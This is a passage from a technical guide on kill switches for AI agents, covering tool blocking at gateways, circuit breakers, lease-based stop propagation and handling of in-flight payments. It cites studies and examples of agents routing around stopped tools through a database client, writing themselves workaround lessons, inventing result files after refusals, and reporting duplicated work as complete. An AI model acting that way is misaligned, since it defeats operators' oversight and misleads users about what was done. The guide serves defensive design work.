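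## Stopping one tool for every agent that uses it

Revoking an agent's credentials does little good when the fault is in a tool. Suppose a bug in an update makes the tool for changing supplier records save new bank details under the wrong supplier. The accounts-payable agent and a purchasing agent that registers new suppliers both use this tool, and both are working properly. Stopping only one of them leaves the other corrupting records, while stopping both also halts work that doesn't need the tool, such as reading invoices. AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP05 Implement dynamic capability toggling* calls it disproportionate to take a whole agent offline over one misbehaving feature, and recommends switches at the gateway for individual tools.

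Stopping a tool also makes sense when an attacker has taken it over, or when one of its operations has become too dangerous, such as changing bank details during a wave of invoice fraud. It is a poor response to a misled agent. If a forged invoice has persuaded the agent to change a supplier's bank details, the agent may well find another way to change them.

### What a rule can match

| Target of the rule | Example | Weakness |
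| --- | --- | --- |
| Tool server | Every tool on the supplier-records server | Also blocks harmless look-ups |
| Tool name | The "update supplier" tool | Misses the same function under another name |
| Operation | "Update supplier", when it changes bank details | The gateway has to read the arguments |
| Argument values | Bank changes for the printing firm only | Misses the same request written differently |

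A tool's name may not be enough to identify it. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), names need only be unique within one server, so two servers may each offer a tool called "search". The name a server gives itself isn't reliable either, so the gateway should add its own prefix for each server, and the rule that stops a tool should match both the prefix and the name.

Since the July revision, clients have to put the tool's name in a header, so a gateway can match it without reading the rest of the request. A server can also mark arguments to be copied into headers if they are text, whole numbers or true-or-false values. Decimals aren't allowed, so a gateway could read an amount in pence this way but not £4,200.50. A script in the sandbox could write a misleading header, so the gateway or the server has to refuse any request whose header doesn't match its body.

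Not every gateway can match arguments. In the gateway agentgateway, for example, ordinary rules select tools by name, and rules about arguments need a separate extension (Learn Cloud Native, 2026). A company with only the ordinary rules can split the tool into separate tools in advance. If reading a record, changing an address and changing bank details are three separate tools, a rule that names the third is enough to stop it.

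Blocking calls by their arguments also weakens the guarantee, because the model writes the arguments. Suppose a rule refuses the action "change bank details", but the tool also accepts a general "update" that can include a new account number. The gateway will apply the rule correctly and still allow the change. Listing the permitted actions and refusing everything else is safer.

If an attacker controls the tool server, the company should block the whole server, not just one tool. A server can change its list of tools at any time, so the attacker could offer a blocked tool again under a new name. Learn Cloud Native recommends blocking individual tools only when the operator trusts the rest of the server.

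### Hiding a tool and refusing its calls

The harness copies tool definitions from the tool server's list into the model's prompt. When a gateway removes a tool from the list, the model will usually stop requesting it, unless the harness is using an old copy of the list.

Under the Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026), each list comes with a period during which the client may treat it as fresh. The default is zero, but an example in the PHP version of the guide sets an hour. With that setting, if the harness fetched the tool list at 13:59 and the company removed a tool at 14:00, the model could go on seeing the tool until 14:59. The server can announce the change sooner, but only to clients that have subscribed to such notices. If the harness can't reach the server when the hour is up, it may keep using the old list.

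After a tool is removed from the list, an open session's history may still show earlier calls to it, and the model could copy one. The gateway therefore also has to refuse calls to the tool. In Tyk's *How to block an MCP tool for all consumers*, an administrator blocks a tool that deletes users, and the gateway removes it from the list. When a tester enters the tool's name by hand, the gateway rejects the call before it reaches the tool server. The server's other tools keep working.

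That test is worth copying, because an administrator's page can show a tool as blocked when it isn't. Aymaan, a user of Archestra's gateway, marked a tool as "Blocked", called it through the gateway and found that it ran normally. He asked whether the policies covered only calls through Archestra's model proxy, and an Archestra employee appeared to confirm that they did.

### Another route to the same record

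Suppose the accounts-payable agent also has a database client, a general tool that runs any command the model writes. The company added it so that the agent could answer questions about overdue invoices. The manager stops the supplier-records tool at 14:00. At 14:01 a clerk asks the agent to enter a paper merchant's new bank details. The gateway blocks the call to the stopped tool, and the agent then writes a database command that makes the same change. The gateway allows this call because the database client isn't on its list of stopped tools.

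Agents do take such detours. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Detour Is the Danger*, made tools for backups, content scans and access checks fail while agents were using them. In 41 of 249 runs, the agent still carried out the sensitive step without the required protection. The failed tools were safeguards, so the figure doesn't directly predict how often an agent would get round a stopped tool, but it shows that agents may work around a tool that fails.

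A database client is also more powerful than the tool it replaces. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) presents a benchmark for this problem in which each task comes with three standard tools, which are always sufficient, and three riskier ones. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) reports that agents often choose the riskier tools anyway, and more often after a tool has failed. Labelling each tool with its level of privilege cut these choices by up to half across the eight models tested. But even with the best combination of labels and instructions, agents completed only 51.1% of scenarios safely, so labels can't replace a block.

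The habit can also carry over to later sessions. In an example from *Lessons from Luck* (2026), a tool failed by chance, and the model using it wrote itself a lesson to try another available tool immediately in future tasks. An agent that mistook a deliberate stop for a fault could save the same advice.

A rule on the database client's arguments wouldn't reliably block the change, because it can be written in many ways in a database language. The company could stop the database client too, but the sandbox script and the purchasing agent may have other ways to make the change. Ma and colleagues conclude that matching tool names isn't enough and that the check should happen where the effect occurs.

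For the supplier records, this means freezing bank details in the database itself. An administrator removes the agents' permission to change them, and the database then refuses the change whether an agent attempts it through the supplier-records tool, the database client or a script. The agents can still read the records, so most of their work continues.

If a freeze covers everybody, the clerks can't repair the records that the bug has already damaged, so they need a separate login that the freeze doesn't affect. If the database client logs in as the owner of the data, it may be able to restore its own permission. A freeze also doesn't affect copies elsewhere, such as the payment service's list of payees, and it doesn't stop payments to accounts that are already wrong. To stop those, the payment service would have to hold payments to any supplier whose details changed after the faulty update.

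Blocking the name is usually quicker, because whoever runs the gateway can do it, while a freeze needs someone with rights over the database. The company should do both, because the freeze makes the stop complete and the gateway can return a clear explanation instead of a puzzling database error.

### What the agent does after a refusal

When a tool call fails, an agent can retry it, try another tool or give up, and the model usually decides which. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) compares three harnesses, including toolkits from OpenAI and LangChain, and in all three the model chooses whether to repeat a failed call. Each harness limits how long the loop can run, one to 40 rounds, one to 40 turns and one to 25 steps.

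An agent that gives up on a task should tell the user. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents refrain from acting when they should, accepts an agent's response to a critical tool failure if the agent reports the failure and says it can't complete the task. The agent fails if it presents a workaround as a complete result or invents the missing information.

*Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tested whether a better message helps. A coding agent had to fetch data from a service that refused it access. In half the runs, software added a note after the failed call, saying that retrying or changing the arguments would not fix the problem and that the agent should tell the user. The experiment ran the agent with two open models, on six tasks each.

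| | With the note | Without it, smaller model | Without it, larger model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Runs in which the agent reported the problem | 100% | 67% | 50% |
| Average requests to the service | 1 | 7.7 | 3.8 |
| Runs in which it wrote a made-up result file | 0% | 33% | 50% |

The percentages are rough because there were so few tasks, and larger commercial models may behave better without help. The difference is still big enough to justify writing a decent error message, which takes almost no effort.

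The position of the note can matter as much as its wording. In a related test on a Llama model, Woo and colleagues deleted the failed call from the conversation and put the note in the user's earlier message. Even "Do not call any tool again" did not stop the model in any of 60 cases. A new message after the failed call stopped it in 59 of 60. A gateway can write only the reply to the call, so the harness would have to add such a message.

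Some kill switches return an error that suggests retrying. Fairvisor's *Kill Switch* describes a gateway that rejects stopped requests with HTTP 429 ("too many requests") and a suggestion to try again in an hour. A client that follows the suggestion will resend its old request, which will go through if the company has lifted the stop by then.

The explanation may also never reach the model. The Model Context Protocol has two kinds of error. A tool error comes back as the result of the call, and harnesses should show it to the model. A protocol error reports a problem with the request itself, and according to the Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, a guide for TypeScript developers, the model never sees it. Tyk's gateway refuses a blocked tool with a protocol error, and its text is only "Requested endpoint is forbidden". A tool error would be better for a deliberate stop. It could read: *An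 administrator has stopped this tool for all agents. Do not retry, and do not make this change with another tool. Tell the user that supplier records can't be changed for now.*

The message should make clear that the refusal is final for the current task, even if the company expects to restore the tool by evening. It should not say when the tool will return, because an agent might wait or schedule another attempt. The model may ignore the message, but the gateway and the freeze will still block the change.

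### The circuit breaker

A circuit breaker stops a failing tool automatically. Software engineers used the pattern long before there were AI agents, to keep a program from overwhelming a service that was already in trouble. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern* describes three states:

- **Closed:** calls go through, and the breaker counts recent failures.
- **Open:** the breaker refuses every call at once, until a timer runs out.
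- **Half-open:** the breaker lets a few calls through as a test. If they succeed, it closes. If any fails, it opens again and restarts the timer.

The names come from electrical circuits, where current flows when the circuit is closed. They are easy to confuse with "fail closed", which means refusing actions when the control system cannot be reached.

AWS's *AGENTOPS04-BP03 Develop fallback behavior and error handling for tool invocations* suggests opening a tool's circuit breaker when half the calls in 60 seconds fail, or after five timeouts in a row, and testing the tool again after 30 seconds. Glama's *Circuit Breaker Plugin* describes a gateway plugin with stricter example settings for a payment tool. These settings open the breaker after two consecutive failures and keep it open for 120 seconds before allowing a single test call.

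Suppose the company uses those settings, its agents call the payment tool every ten seconds, and the payment service fails at 14:00:00.

| Time | What happens | State afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14:00:00 | A payment call fails | Closed |
| 14:00:10 | A second call fails | Open |
| 14:00:20 to 14:02:00 | The breaker refuses 11 calls | Open |
| 14:02:10 | The next call goes through as a test, and fails | Open |
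| 14:04:10 | Another test call fails | Open |

If the fault lasts an hour, 31 calls reach the payment service instead of 360. When a test call succeeds, payments resume automatically.

The thresholds can miss a tool that fails often but is rarely used. By default, the plugin calculates a failure rate only after ten calls in a minute. A tool that is called four times a minute and fails every second time never reaches ten calls in a minute or five failures in a row, so its breaker stays closed.

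A circuit breaker also works by counting errors, but harmful calls, such as payments to a forger, often complete without one. The faulty supplier-records tool returns a success message each time it saves bank details under the wrong name, so its breaker would never open.

The automatic recovery is the other reason not to use a breaker as a kill switch. Microsoft's pattern lets an administrator force the breaker open, but this restarts the timer, and when the timer runs out the breaker lets test requests through again. With a payment tool, each test is a real payment. Microsoft also says a breaker can record refused requests and replay them once the service recovers, which would send the payments the manager meant to stop. A deliberate stop needs a separate kill record with no timer, and the gateway should check that record before the breaker. The company can test a repaired tool with a harmless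 health check instead of a real payment.

### The cost to agents that share the tool

If the refunds agent normally sends 60 refunds an hour, stopping the shared payment tool for four hours over a problem with supplier invoices delays 240 refunds. When the tool works properly and only one agent is misusing it, the company can block just that agent from using it. Tyk recommends blocking a tool entirely if nobody should reach it, and setting rules for each caller if some should keep access.

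A breaker shared between providers can block working calls by accident. Suppose the payment tool sends supplier payments through a bank and refunds through a card company, and the bank's system fails. If six of the ten calls in a minute go to the bank, the failure rate is 60%, and a breaker set at 50% blocks the refunds too, although the card company is working. If only four go to the bank, the rate is 40%, and the breaker may keep letting calls through while every supplier payment fails. Microsoft warns about both errors. A separate breaker for each provider avoids them.

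One agent can also trip the breaker for the others. The plugin counts any result marked as an error, and under the Model Context Protocol this includes errors caused by bad arguments, such as a date in the wrong format. With the payment settings, an accounts-payable agent that sends two malformed requests in a row would cut off refunds for two minutes. An attacker who can get malformed invoices into the system could cause this repeatedly. The breaker should count only errors that suggest a fault in the tool.

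AWS advises companies to plan what each agent will do without a given tool, and to test the plan. It suggests falling back to a second tool, then to a reduced service, then to a person, and storing this order in the company's register of tools. This is good advice for an outage, but if the manager has stopped the payment tool because of forged invoices, an automatic switch to a second payment tool would send the money anyway. The kill record should therefore also cover every fallback that can make the same payment, leaving clerks to send urgent refunds by hand.

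## Getting the order to every enforcement point in time

A kill record has no effect at a gateway that hasn't read it. The payables company has three gateways, in front of the payment service, the supplier records and the model, and it keeps its kill records in one central store. When the manager orders a stop at 14:00:00, the order has to get from the store to all three gateways, and the stop is complete only when the last one has read it.

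### Four ways to deliver the order

| Method | Steps | Longest delay when messages get through | Effect of a lost message |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Push | The store sends the record to every gateway and resends it until each one confirms | One delivery | The agent carries on until a later copy arrives |
| Polling | Each gateway asks the store for the current records at a fixed interval | One interval and one round trip | The agent carries on until a later poll succeeds |
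| Central check | The gateway asks the store before it admits each call | One reply, because the store may clear a call just before the order | The gateway has no answer and must either refuse the call or allow it |
| Lease | The store lets each gateway admit the agent's calls for a short term, keeps renewing that permission, and stops renewing it after a kill | The length of the lease | A lost renewal can stop an agent that nobody meant to stop |

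Pushing the order is the quickest method when the network is working. But one unreachable recipient either holds up the whole operation or keeps its access, according to *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026).

Push also spreads mistakes quickly. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, has a system that sends configuration changes to all its servers within seconds. Cloudflare reported that on 5 December 2025 its staff used this system to turn off an internal testing tool, and servers running an older version of its software began returning errors. The fault was in the code for switching off a rule, and nobody had noticed it for seven years, according to sysdesign-wiki's *Cloudflare outage on December 5, 2025* (2025). Cloudflare concluded that near-instant changes are "rarely necessary" and decided to release configuration in stages, as it does with software.

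A kill record is one of the rare changes that need to go to every gateway at once, since a staged release would leave the agent running at the last gateways to receive it. The company can still release changes to the gateways' code and the record format in stages. It can also keep the records simple enough for the store to reject malformed ones before sending them.

Checking each call centrally removes the need for copies of the records. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) describes a system that works this way, so that a stop takes effect on the agent's next action. Every request has to wait for the check, and the paper treats this as a strict limit on how long the check can take. Belsky, in *How to Stop a Rogue AI Agent in Production*, recommends a check at a gateway for agents that run as several copies, because otherwise each copy has to poll for the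 order itself. He claims a response in under a second, but this is for his own product, which is still an early version.

### Adding up the delay

The cut-off time is easiest to calculate for polling. Let *P* be the polling interval and *m* the longest time a request and its reply can take together. In the worst case, the store answers a poll just before the manager's order arrives. The gateway sends its next request *P* seconds after the last one and has the kill record within another *m* seconds, so the cut-off time is at most *P* + *m*.

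If that next poll fails, the gateway keeps using its old copy of the records. The delay then depends on how old a copy it may use. Let *C* be this cache lifetime, counted from the copy's arrival, and let ε be the most that the gateway's clock can fall behind during it. If the gateway refuses calls once the copy is too old, then

*cut-off time* ≤ *C* + *m* + ε.

*C* should be longer than *P* + *m*, or copies could expire before their replacements arrive. The second figure is therefore the larger one, and the only one the company can promise. If the gateway instead allows calls after its copy expires, the delay has no upper limit.

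He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Execution Broker*, measured this delay on a program that stands between agents and a company's cloud accounts. The program polled for revocations every five seconds and discarded its copy of them after five. After a revocation, it took at most 5.2 seconds to refuse all requests and 2.6 on average, about half the polling interval, as expected if orders come at random moments. When the researchers simulated a lost connection to the revocation service, the program refused everything as soon as its copy expired. They ran it on a fast private network, so a company with offices on several continents should expect a larger *m*.

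The payables company might have these settings, with one second each for *m* and ε:

| Gateway | Polling interval | Cache lifetime | Cut-off if polls succeed | Cut-off the company can promise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payments | 5 s | 15 s | 6 s | 17 s |
| Supplier records | 10 s | 30 s | 11 s | 32 s |
| Model | 30 s | 300 s | 31 s | 302 s |

At one payment every ten seconds, the batch script could send two more forged payments, worth £8,400, before the payment gateway is certain to refuse them. But *D* for the whole agent is 302 seconds, because the model gateway may keep using its copy for five minutes.

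Delays add up when one cache feeds another. If the payment gateway gets its records from a regional relay whose copy can be 60 seconds old, the relay adds up to 62 seconds, and the promised stop time for payments rises from 17 seconds to 79.

### When nobody answers

Suppose the store pushes the kill record to the payment gateway at 14:00:00 and receives no confirmation. The record may have been lost on the way, the gateway may have stopped the payments but its confirmation was lost, or the gateway may have crashed. The store can't distinguish these cases because it receives no confirmation in any of them, and resending the record won't help while the connection is down.

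Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, solved a similar problem for shared files. Workstations kept local copies of files, and the server had to avoid changing a file while a workstation was relying on its copy. They used leases, which give the holder specified rights for a limited time. If the server can't reach a workstation, it waits until the lease expires and then makes the change. By then the workstation has stopped relying on its copy, so the server doesn't need a reply.

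In a kill switch, the gateway holds the lease and may admit the agent's calls only while the lease is valid. To stop the agent, the store stops renewing the lease. Once the term has passed, the manager knows that the gateway is refusing the calls, even without knowing why the gateway has not responded. A polled copy that the gateway must discard at a certain age works in much the same way, so the company's three gateways already have a form of lease.

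Gray and Cheriton have the holder make the allowance for delays. If the server grants a term *t*, the holder uses only

max(0, *t* − *delivery and processing time* − *clock allowance*).

With a 30-second lease and two allowances of one second each, the gateway stops after 28 seconds by its own clock, and the store can guarantee a stop within 30 seconds. With a two-second lease, the gateway could never admit anything, because the allowances would take up the whole lease.

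A clock error is dangerous if the store's clock runs fast, because the store then treats the lease as over too soon, or if the gateway's clock runs slow, because the gateway then admits calls for too long. The opposite errors only cause extra renewals or an early stop.

Machine designers follow the same principle when they wire an emergency stop so that the machine runs only while current flows through it. Pressing the button stops the current, and so does a cut wire or a power failure. On many trains, air pressure holds the brakes off, so a burst hose stops the train. A lease depends on regular renewals in the same way, and permission lapses when they stop arriving.

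For a kill switch, the store should send lease renewals to an enforcement point that the agent can't control. Kelly describes a developer's dead man's switch that terminates an agent if the agent stops sending a regular signal. He likes this design because normal operation tests it constantly, and a fault shows up as a false alarm. Leases share that advantage, but the dead man's switch won't stop a misbehaving agent that keeps sending its signal. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), the issuer of the agent's credentials withdraws a permission when its lease expires, without needing the agent's cooperation.

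The enforcement point must also act when the lease ends. *AI-Paging* (2026), a design for directing requests to AI services, removes the network rules that carry the traffic. Engineers can then check the rules in force against the valid leases to find any rule whose lease has ended. For work that never passes through a gateway, such as deleting files in the sandbox, the company needs a program on each machine that kills the container when its lease lapses.

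A 30-second lease allows three payments if an agent makes one every ten seconds, but 3,000 if it makes a hundred per second. Parakhin therefore proposes leases that expire after a fixed number of operations. He simulated an agent making 100 calls per time step. It made 6,000 unauthorised calls under a 60-step lease and 500 when a pushed stop order took five steps to arrive. Under a 50-call lease, it made 50. These figures follow arithmetically from the settings he chose and don't show how real systems perform.

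Parakhin's limit applies separately to each permission. If each of the 42 loops had its own allowance of five payments, the agent could still make 210 payments after the stop, worth £882,000. A shared allowance of five would limit the loss to £21,000. A count also sets no deadline, so an idle session could make its last payment a week after the stop. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) likewise limits a lease by admitted actions instead of time, partly to simplify its mathematics. A kill switch needs both a count limit and a time limit, with the lease ending at whichever comes first.

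### The price of failing closed

A gateway that can't reach the store can either refuse calls (fail closed) or allow them (fail open). A lease fails closed, so when the store is down, every agent that depends on it stops once its lease lapses. A store that is available 99.9% of the time is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month.

A single outage can exceed several months' allowed downtime. On 20 August 2026, several Google Cloud services in one region, including the one that manages identities and access, had serious faults for two hours and 22 minutes (Google Cloud, 2026), which is more downtime than 99.9% availability allows in three months.

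A longer lease lets agents continue through short outages but delays a stop when the store can't reach a gateway. In this table the store renews each lease every five seconds, so at most five seconds of a lease have run when the store fails. The batch script makes one payment every ten seconds.

| Lease length, and longest cut-off | Payments before the cut-off | Time agents lose in one 43-minute outage | Time agents lose in 43 one-minute outages |
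| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 seconds | 2 (£8,400) | 43 minutes | 36 minutes |
| 1 minute | 6 (£25,200) | 42 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 30 (£126,000) | 38 minutes | None |
| 60 minutes | 360 (£1,512,000) | None | None |

A one-minute lease looks like a good choice for payments. It covers most of a brief interruption, and only a very long lease would help much during a long interruption. Spending money on a more reliable store is better than extending the lease.

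The company can also combine a lease with push. An ordinary stop then takes a second or two, and the lease matters only where the push fails. The Andrew file system, an early system for sharing files across many computers, combined push with a poll every ten minutes in case a push failed. Gray and Cheriton argued that a short lease would have been adequate and would not have left a disconnected computer with old data.

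Riskier actions can have shorter leases. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* divides a base period by a risk weight, which in its example gives 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing. Payments would need a weight of 60 to get the one-minute lease. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) handles long jobs by repeatedly renewing a short permission, and each renewal adds an entry to the audit log.

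Short leases don't need much traffic. Gray and Cheriton found that a ten-second lease reduced checking traffic to a tenth of what a check on every access would need. The agent's loops can make 7,560 payment-service calls an hour, but a ten-second lease for the whole gateway needs only 360 renewals an hour. A large company that gave every session its own short lease would need far more renewals. In *Using Leases to Support Server-Driven Consistency in Large-Scale Systems*, Yin, Alvisi and colleagues combined a short lease on a group of items with longer leases on the individual items. This cut the servers' messages by 40% in a simulation of web traffic.

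If a kill switch fails open, meaning that it lets requests through when its check breaks, an attacker can disable it by blocking the connection to the store. He and Yu's program fails closed for this reason. Failing open makes sense for enforcing usage limits, since letting a customer exceed one for an hour does little harm. In June 2025, a policy change with blank fields crashed the program that checks requests to Google Cloud. The faulty data had spread worldwide within seconds, according to Google's report, which Willison (2025) quotes. Google promised to make the check fail open, according to a copy of the report published by Ventrata, a customer.

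The payables company could use different rules for different actions and agents. An agent could keep reading invoices with an old copy of the kill records, while payments and changes to bank details fail closed. An agent that watches for fraud is a harder case, because stopping it may let forgeries through. Its lease could be longer, with a clerk ready to take over if it stops.

The 43 minutes also exclude recovery time. Amazon's cloud service uses leases to manage the physical servers that run its customers' machines. In October 2025, a database failure stopped it from renewing these leases. Customers' existing machines kept running, but new ones couldn't start on a server without a lease. When the database came back at 2:25 am, there were so many leases to re-establish that attempts timed out and had to be queued again. Engineers had to limit incoming work and restart some of the management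 computers, and it took until 5:28 am for all the servers to have leases again, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. Gateways should therefore wait for a random interval before requesting a new lease, and the store should process the most important requests first.

### Orders that arrive out of sequence

A gateway can end up in the wrong state if two orders arrive out of sequence, even when every order is delivered. Suppose the manager stops the agent at 14:00, decides it was a false alarm and restores it at 14:10. The restore order to the payment gateway gets stuck in a retry queue. At 14:12 she finds another forgery and stops the agent again. The second stop order reaches the gateway at 14:12:01, and the delayed restore order at 14:12:05. If the gateway applies whichever order arrived last, payments resume while the manager's screen shows the agent as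 stopped.

The store can prevent this by numbering its orders. If the first kill is 7, the restore is 8 and the second kill is 9, a gateway that has applied 9 ignores 8. Timestamps are less reliable, because a kill sent from a computer whose clock is three minutes slow would appear older than the restore. Each order should also contain the full list of kill records, so that a gateway that has missed an order doesn't have to reconstruct it. After a restart, the gateway should fetch the latest list before it admits anything.

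The gateway has to compare the numbers at the moment it applies the order. The Amazon outage began because a program made this comparison too early. Several copies of the program were updating the internet addresses of a database service, and each checked only once, at the start, that its plan was newer than the current one. One copy was badly delayed. By the time it reached the main address, another copy had installed a newer plan, and the delayed copy overwrote it with its older plan. A clean-up job then deleted the older plan along with all the addresses in it, and staff had to repair the damage by hand. If the comparison and the update are a single database operation, a newer order can't be applied between them.

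If the company keeps the store on three machines and needs any two of them to be working, its expected downtime falls from 43 minutes a month to about eight seconds, provided that the machines fail independently. But if the manager writes the kill record to one machine and the gateway renews its lease from another that hasn't received the record, the agent keeps running.

He and Yu recommend a consensus system, in which the machines agree on each change. With three machines, both a kill and a renewal need two to agree. Any two pairs of the three share a machine, so a renewal can't miss a confirmed kill. The manager's screen should show the kill as pending until two machines have confirmed it, and that wait counts towards *D*.

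If a network split leaves the manager able to reach only one of the three machines, consensus prevents her from recording the kill, while the other two may keep renewing the agent's lease. She then needs another route, such as phoning a colleague who can reach the gateway. Consensus also doesn't protect against bad data, because all three machines would store the same blank fields that crashed Google's check.

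A gateway may also check its lease, freeze for 40 seconds while its host machine is busy, and then send a payment after the lease has expired. A fencing token, which is a number attached to each permission, can prevent this. The service receiving the action refuses any number below its minimum. To stop the agent, the store raises the minimum from 7 to 8, and the service then refuses anything marked 7. This only works if the service has received the new minimum. An outside bank probably won't check the token, so the company would need its own small program in front of the payment service to do so.

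He and Yu use one similar number, called a revocation epoch, for their whole system. Raising it to stop one agent would also cancel every other agent's pending permissions, so a separate number for each agent is better. These numbers also help after an agent is restored, because a payment request approved before the stop still has the old number and can't go through.

### Who may write, override or lift a kill record

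The agent must not be able to switch off its own kill switch, which is the first requirement in learn-traeai's *Kill Switches, Circuit Breakers, and Canary Tokens*. The agent's credentials should not let it change the store, the gateways' settings or their clocks, since it could extend its own lease by setting a gateway's clock back. The store should sign each order and the gateways should check the signature. Otherwise, anyone who can send a message to a gateway could forge a restore order, or forge a kill order and halt the company's payments.

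More people should be able to stop an agent than to restore it, because restoring it by mistake can send money to a forger, while a mistaken stop delays some invoices. The company could let any member of the finance team stop the payables agent but require two named managers to restore it. The managers should clear its queue first, because the platform may deliver pending work as soon as the agent resumes, as Belsky's product does.

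Some products let a kill record expire. Fairvisor's gateway checks a record's optional expiry time on every request. After that time it ignores the record and traffic resumes automatically, as it does with a circuit breaker. This may be convenient for a billing dispute, but it is a bad way to end a stop over forged invoices. The course from learn-traeai says that a person should have to re-enable the agent, and a kill record's date should at most remind somebody to review it.

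Fairvisor also has an override that turns off all kill-switch checks until a set time. The time limit is a good feature because the stops come back when it expires. But a manager who used the override to free one wrongly blocked agent would also release every agent the company had stopped for good reason, so it is safer to remove the one mistaken record.

When the store is down, staff will be tempted to turn off the checks so that urgent work can continue. He and Yu instead provide a separate "break-glass" route. A person signs an emergency request with credentials that no agent holds, and the system checks the request against its own policy, raises an alert and keeps a permanent record. A clerk could then pay a supplier who can't wait, while the agent's payments remain blocked.

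## Calls already sent and work left half done

Once every gateway has the kill record, the agent can't start another payment, but payments it has already sent may still go through. These in-flight calls, which have been sent but whose outcome isn't yet known, are the main reason the settling time can be much longer than the cut-off time.

### Five states of one payment

Suppose the manager's stop order arrives after the model in the printing firm's session has generated a request to pay the forged invoice. The company's remaining options depend on how far that request has got.

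| State of the call | Where the £4,200 payment is | What the company can still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not sent | In the harness's queue, or waiting at the gateway | Refuse it, and no money moves |
| Sent | On its way to the payment service | Send a cancellation after it, which may arrive too late |
| Accepted | In the payment service's own queue for the next bank run | Ask the service to withdraw it, if the service allows that |
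| Completed | In the forger's account | Ask the bank to recover it, and report the fraud |
| Unknown | In any of the other four states, because no reply came back | Find out which, before anyone retries or restarts anything |

A company has full control of a payment only before sending it. PolicyLayer's *What is a Kill Switch for AI Agents?* says that no pending call can bypass the company's switch, but also that calls already forwarded to a tool server "cannot be stopped". Both statements can be true, but a customer who reads only the first will expect the switch to stop more than it can.

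A payment can also go out despite a stop if the stop arrives after the gateway's check but before the payment leaves. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for containing faults among several agents. It prevents this problem with a lock that only one operation can hold at a time. The gateway takes the lock, checks again that the action is allowed, and records it in a journal before carrying it out. A stop order needs the same lock. Each action is therefore either in the journal before the stop or refused after it, and staff have a list of everything that may have gone out.

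### Why hanging up doesn't cancel the work

After the harness sends a request to a payment service, the service works from its own copy. Closing the connection stops the harness from receiving the reply, but the service can still finish the payment. Under some protocols, servers are supposed to treat a closed connection as a cancellation, but the server still has to act on it.

The same thing can happen on a single machine. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) reports a test in which someone pressed Ctrl-C during a 30-second command. The harness immediately returned "aborted before completion", but in all three trials the command ran to the end and made its change. Killing the whole process group would have ended it. The paper also recommends different messages for a call that did not run and one that did not finish, because without a clear message the model has to guess which happened.

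Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, points out that a timeout also looks the same whether the service never ran the request, ran it and lost the reply, or will run it later. If the payment request times out at 14:00, staff who find no payment in the service's records at 14:02 can't tell whether the request was lost or is in a queue and will go through at 14:09.

Li proves this. Take any policy that checks and then retries, and suppose it always finishes the job within a time *T* when the first request is lost. If the first request is instead delayed by more than *T* plus the time a payment takes to show up in the records, the policy has exactly the same evidence as if the request were lost, so it retries and the company pays twice.

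Waiting solves the problem only if the service guarantees a maximum delay. Let Δ be the longest time a request can stay in flight, and λ the longest time before a completed payment appears in the records. Staff who check the records Δ + λ after the request was sent can tell whether the payment service has paid. If Δ is ten minutes and λ is two, they can tell at 14:12 for a request sent at 14:00. Li notes that few services publish such a limit, and without one the company can't put a maximum on its settling time.

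Li tested nine recent models on six simulated services, in 25,930 episodes with injected faults. When a request had succeeded and only the reply was lost, the strongest models checked first, and they repeated the action in only 0.5% of episodes. When the request was still in progress, they repeated it in 56%. In 90% of all episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed. After a stop, staff should therefore rely on the payment service's records rather than the agent's last message.

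In Zhan and colleagues' experiments on a smart-home service with a corrupted schedule, the typical run had already carried out seven bad lamp commands when a late alert came. Another 13 were still preventable, the first of them due 7.6 seconds later. Control orders to the busiest site took up to 2.3 seconds at the 99th percentile, so a prompt stop would usually arrive in time to prevent those 13, though not the first seven.

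In the other workloads, agents had issued only one of the 76 harmful actions that were still preventable when the alert came. Cancelling queued calls would have prevented almost none of the harm, because the agents hadn't yet requested the other 75. Staff need to stop the agents' loops as well as empty the queue.

### Keys, status queries and a deliberate delay

An idempotency key is a label that the caller attaches to a request so that the service carries it out at most once. If the same key arrives again, the service returns the first result instead of repeating the action. In Li's experiments, offering a key for every action that changes something cut duplicates from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key off the first attempt or changed it on the retry.

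Idempotency keys help an agent that is continuing its work, but they are little help after a stop. Resending the forged payment with its old key would show whether the first attempt had worked, but if it hadn't, the second would pay the forger. The operator needs a status query, which checks the payment without changing anything. Some services don't offer one, and others are slow to show recent actions. One of Li's simulated social networks has no way to list posts, and the simulated mail system takes two minutes to show a sent message.

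A delay queue works better with a stop, because it keeps each action in the "not sent" state for longer. In the batch of forged invoices, 30 payments had gone out in the five minutes before the manager noticed. If the company had held every payment for ten minutes, all 30 would still have been in the queue and the company would have lost nothing. With a two-minute hold, it would have caught the last 12 and lost the other 18, worth £75,600.

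The queue delays every payment by ten minutes. That hardly matters for an invoice due in 30 days, but it would annoy a customer waiting at a counter for a refund. The queue has to check the kill records both when it receives a payment and when it releases one. Staff should also remove the forged payments from the queue before service resumes.

A fixed delay only helps if someone notices the problem in time. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) holds outgoing actions in an "outbox" until the system has checked the task as a whole. Until then, file changes exist only in a separate copy that the system can discard. In a test of 45 risky workflows, checks modelled on existing defences caught 14 before any harm, and Cordon caught all 45. The perfect score isn't very surprising, since the researchers wrote the workflows themselves, but the design is sensible. Undoing local changes took a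 median of 4.17 milliseconds.

Cordon's rules for recovering from a crash would also suit a stop. Cordon doesn't resend an action unless it has evidence that the earlier attempt failed, and it leaves partly executed work for a person to review.

### Transactions and compensating actions

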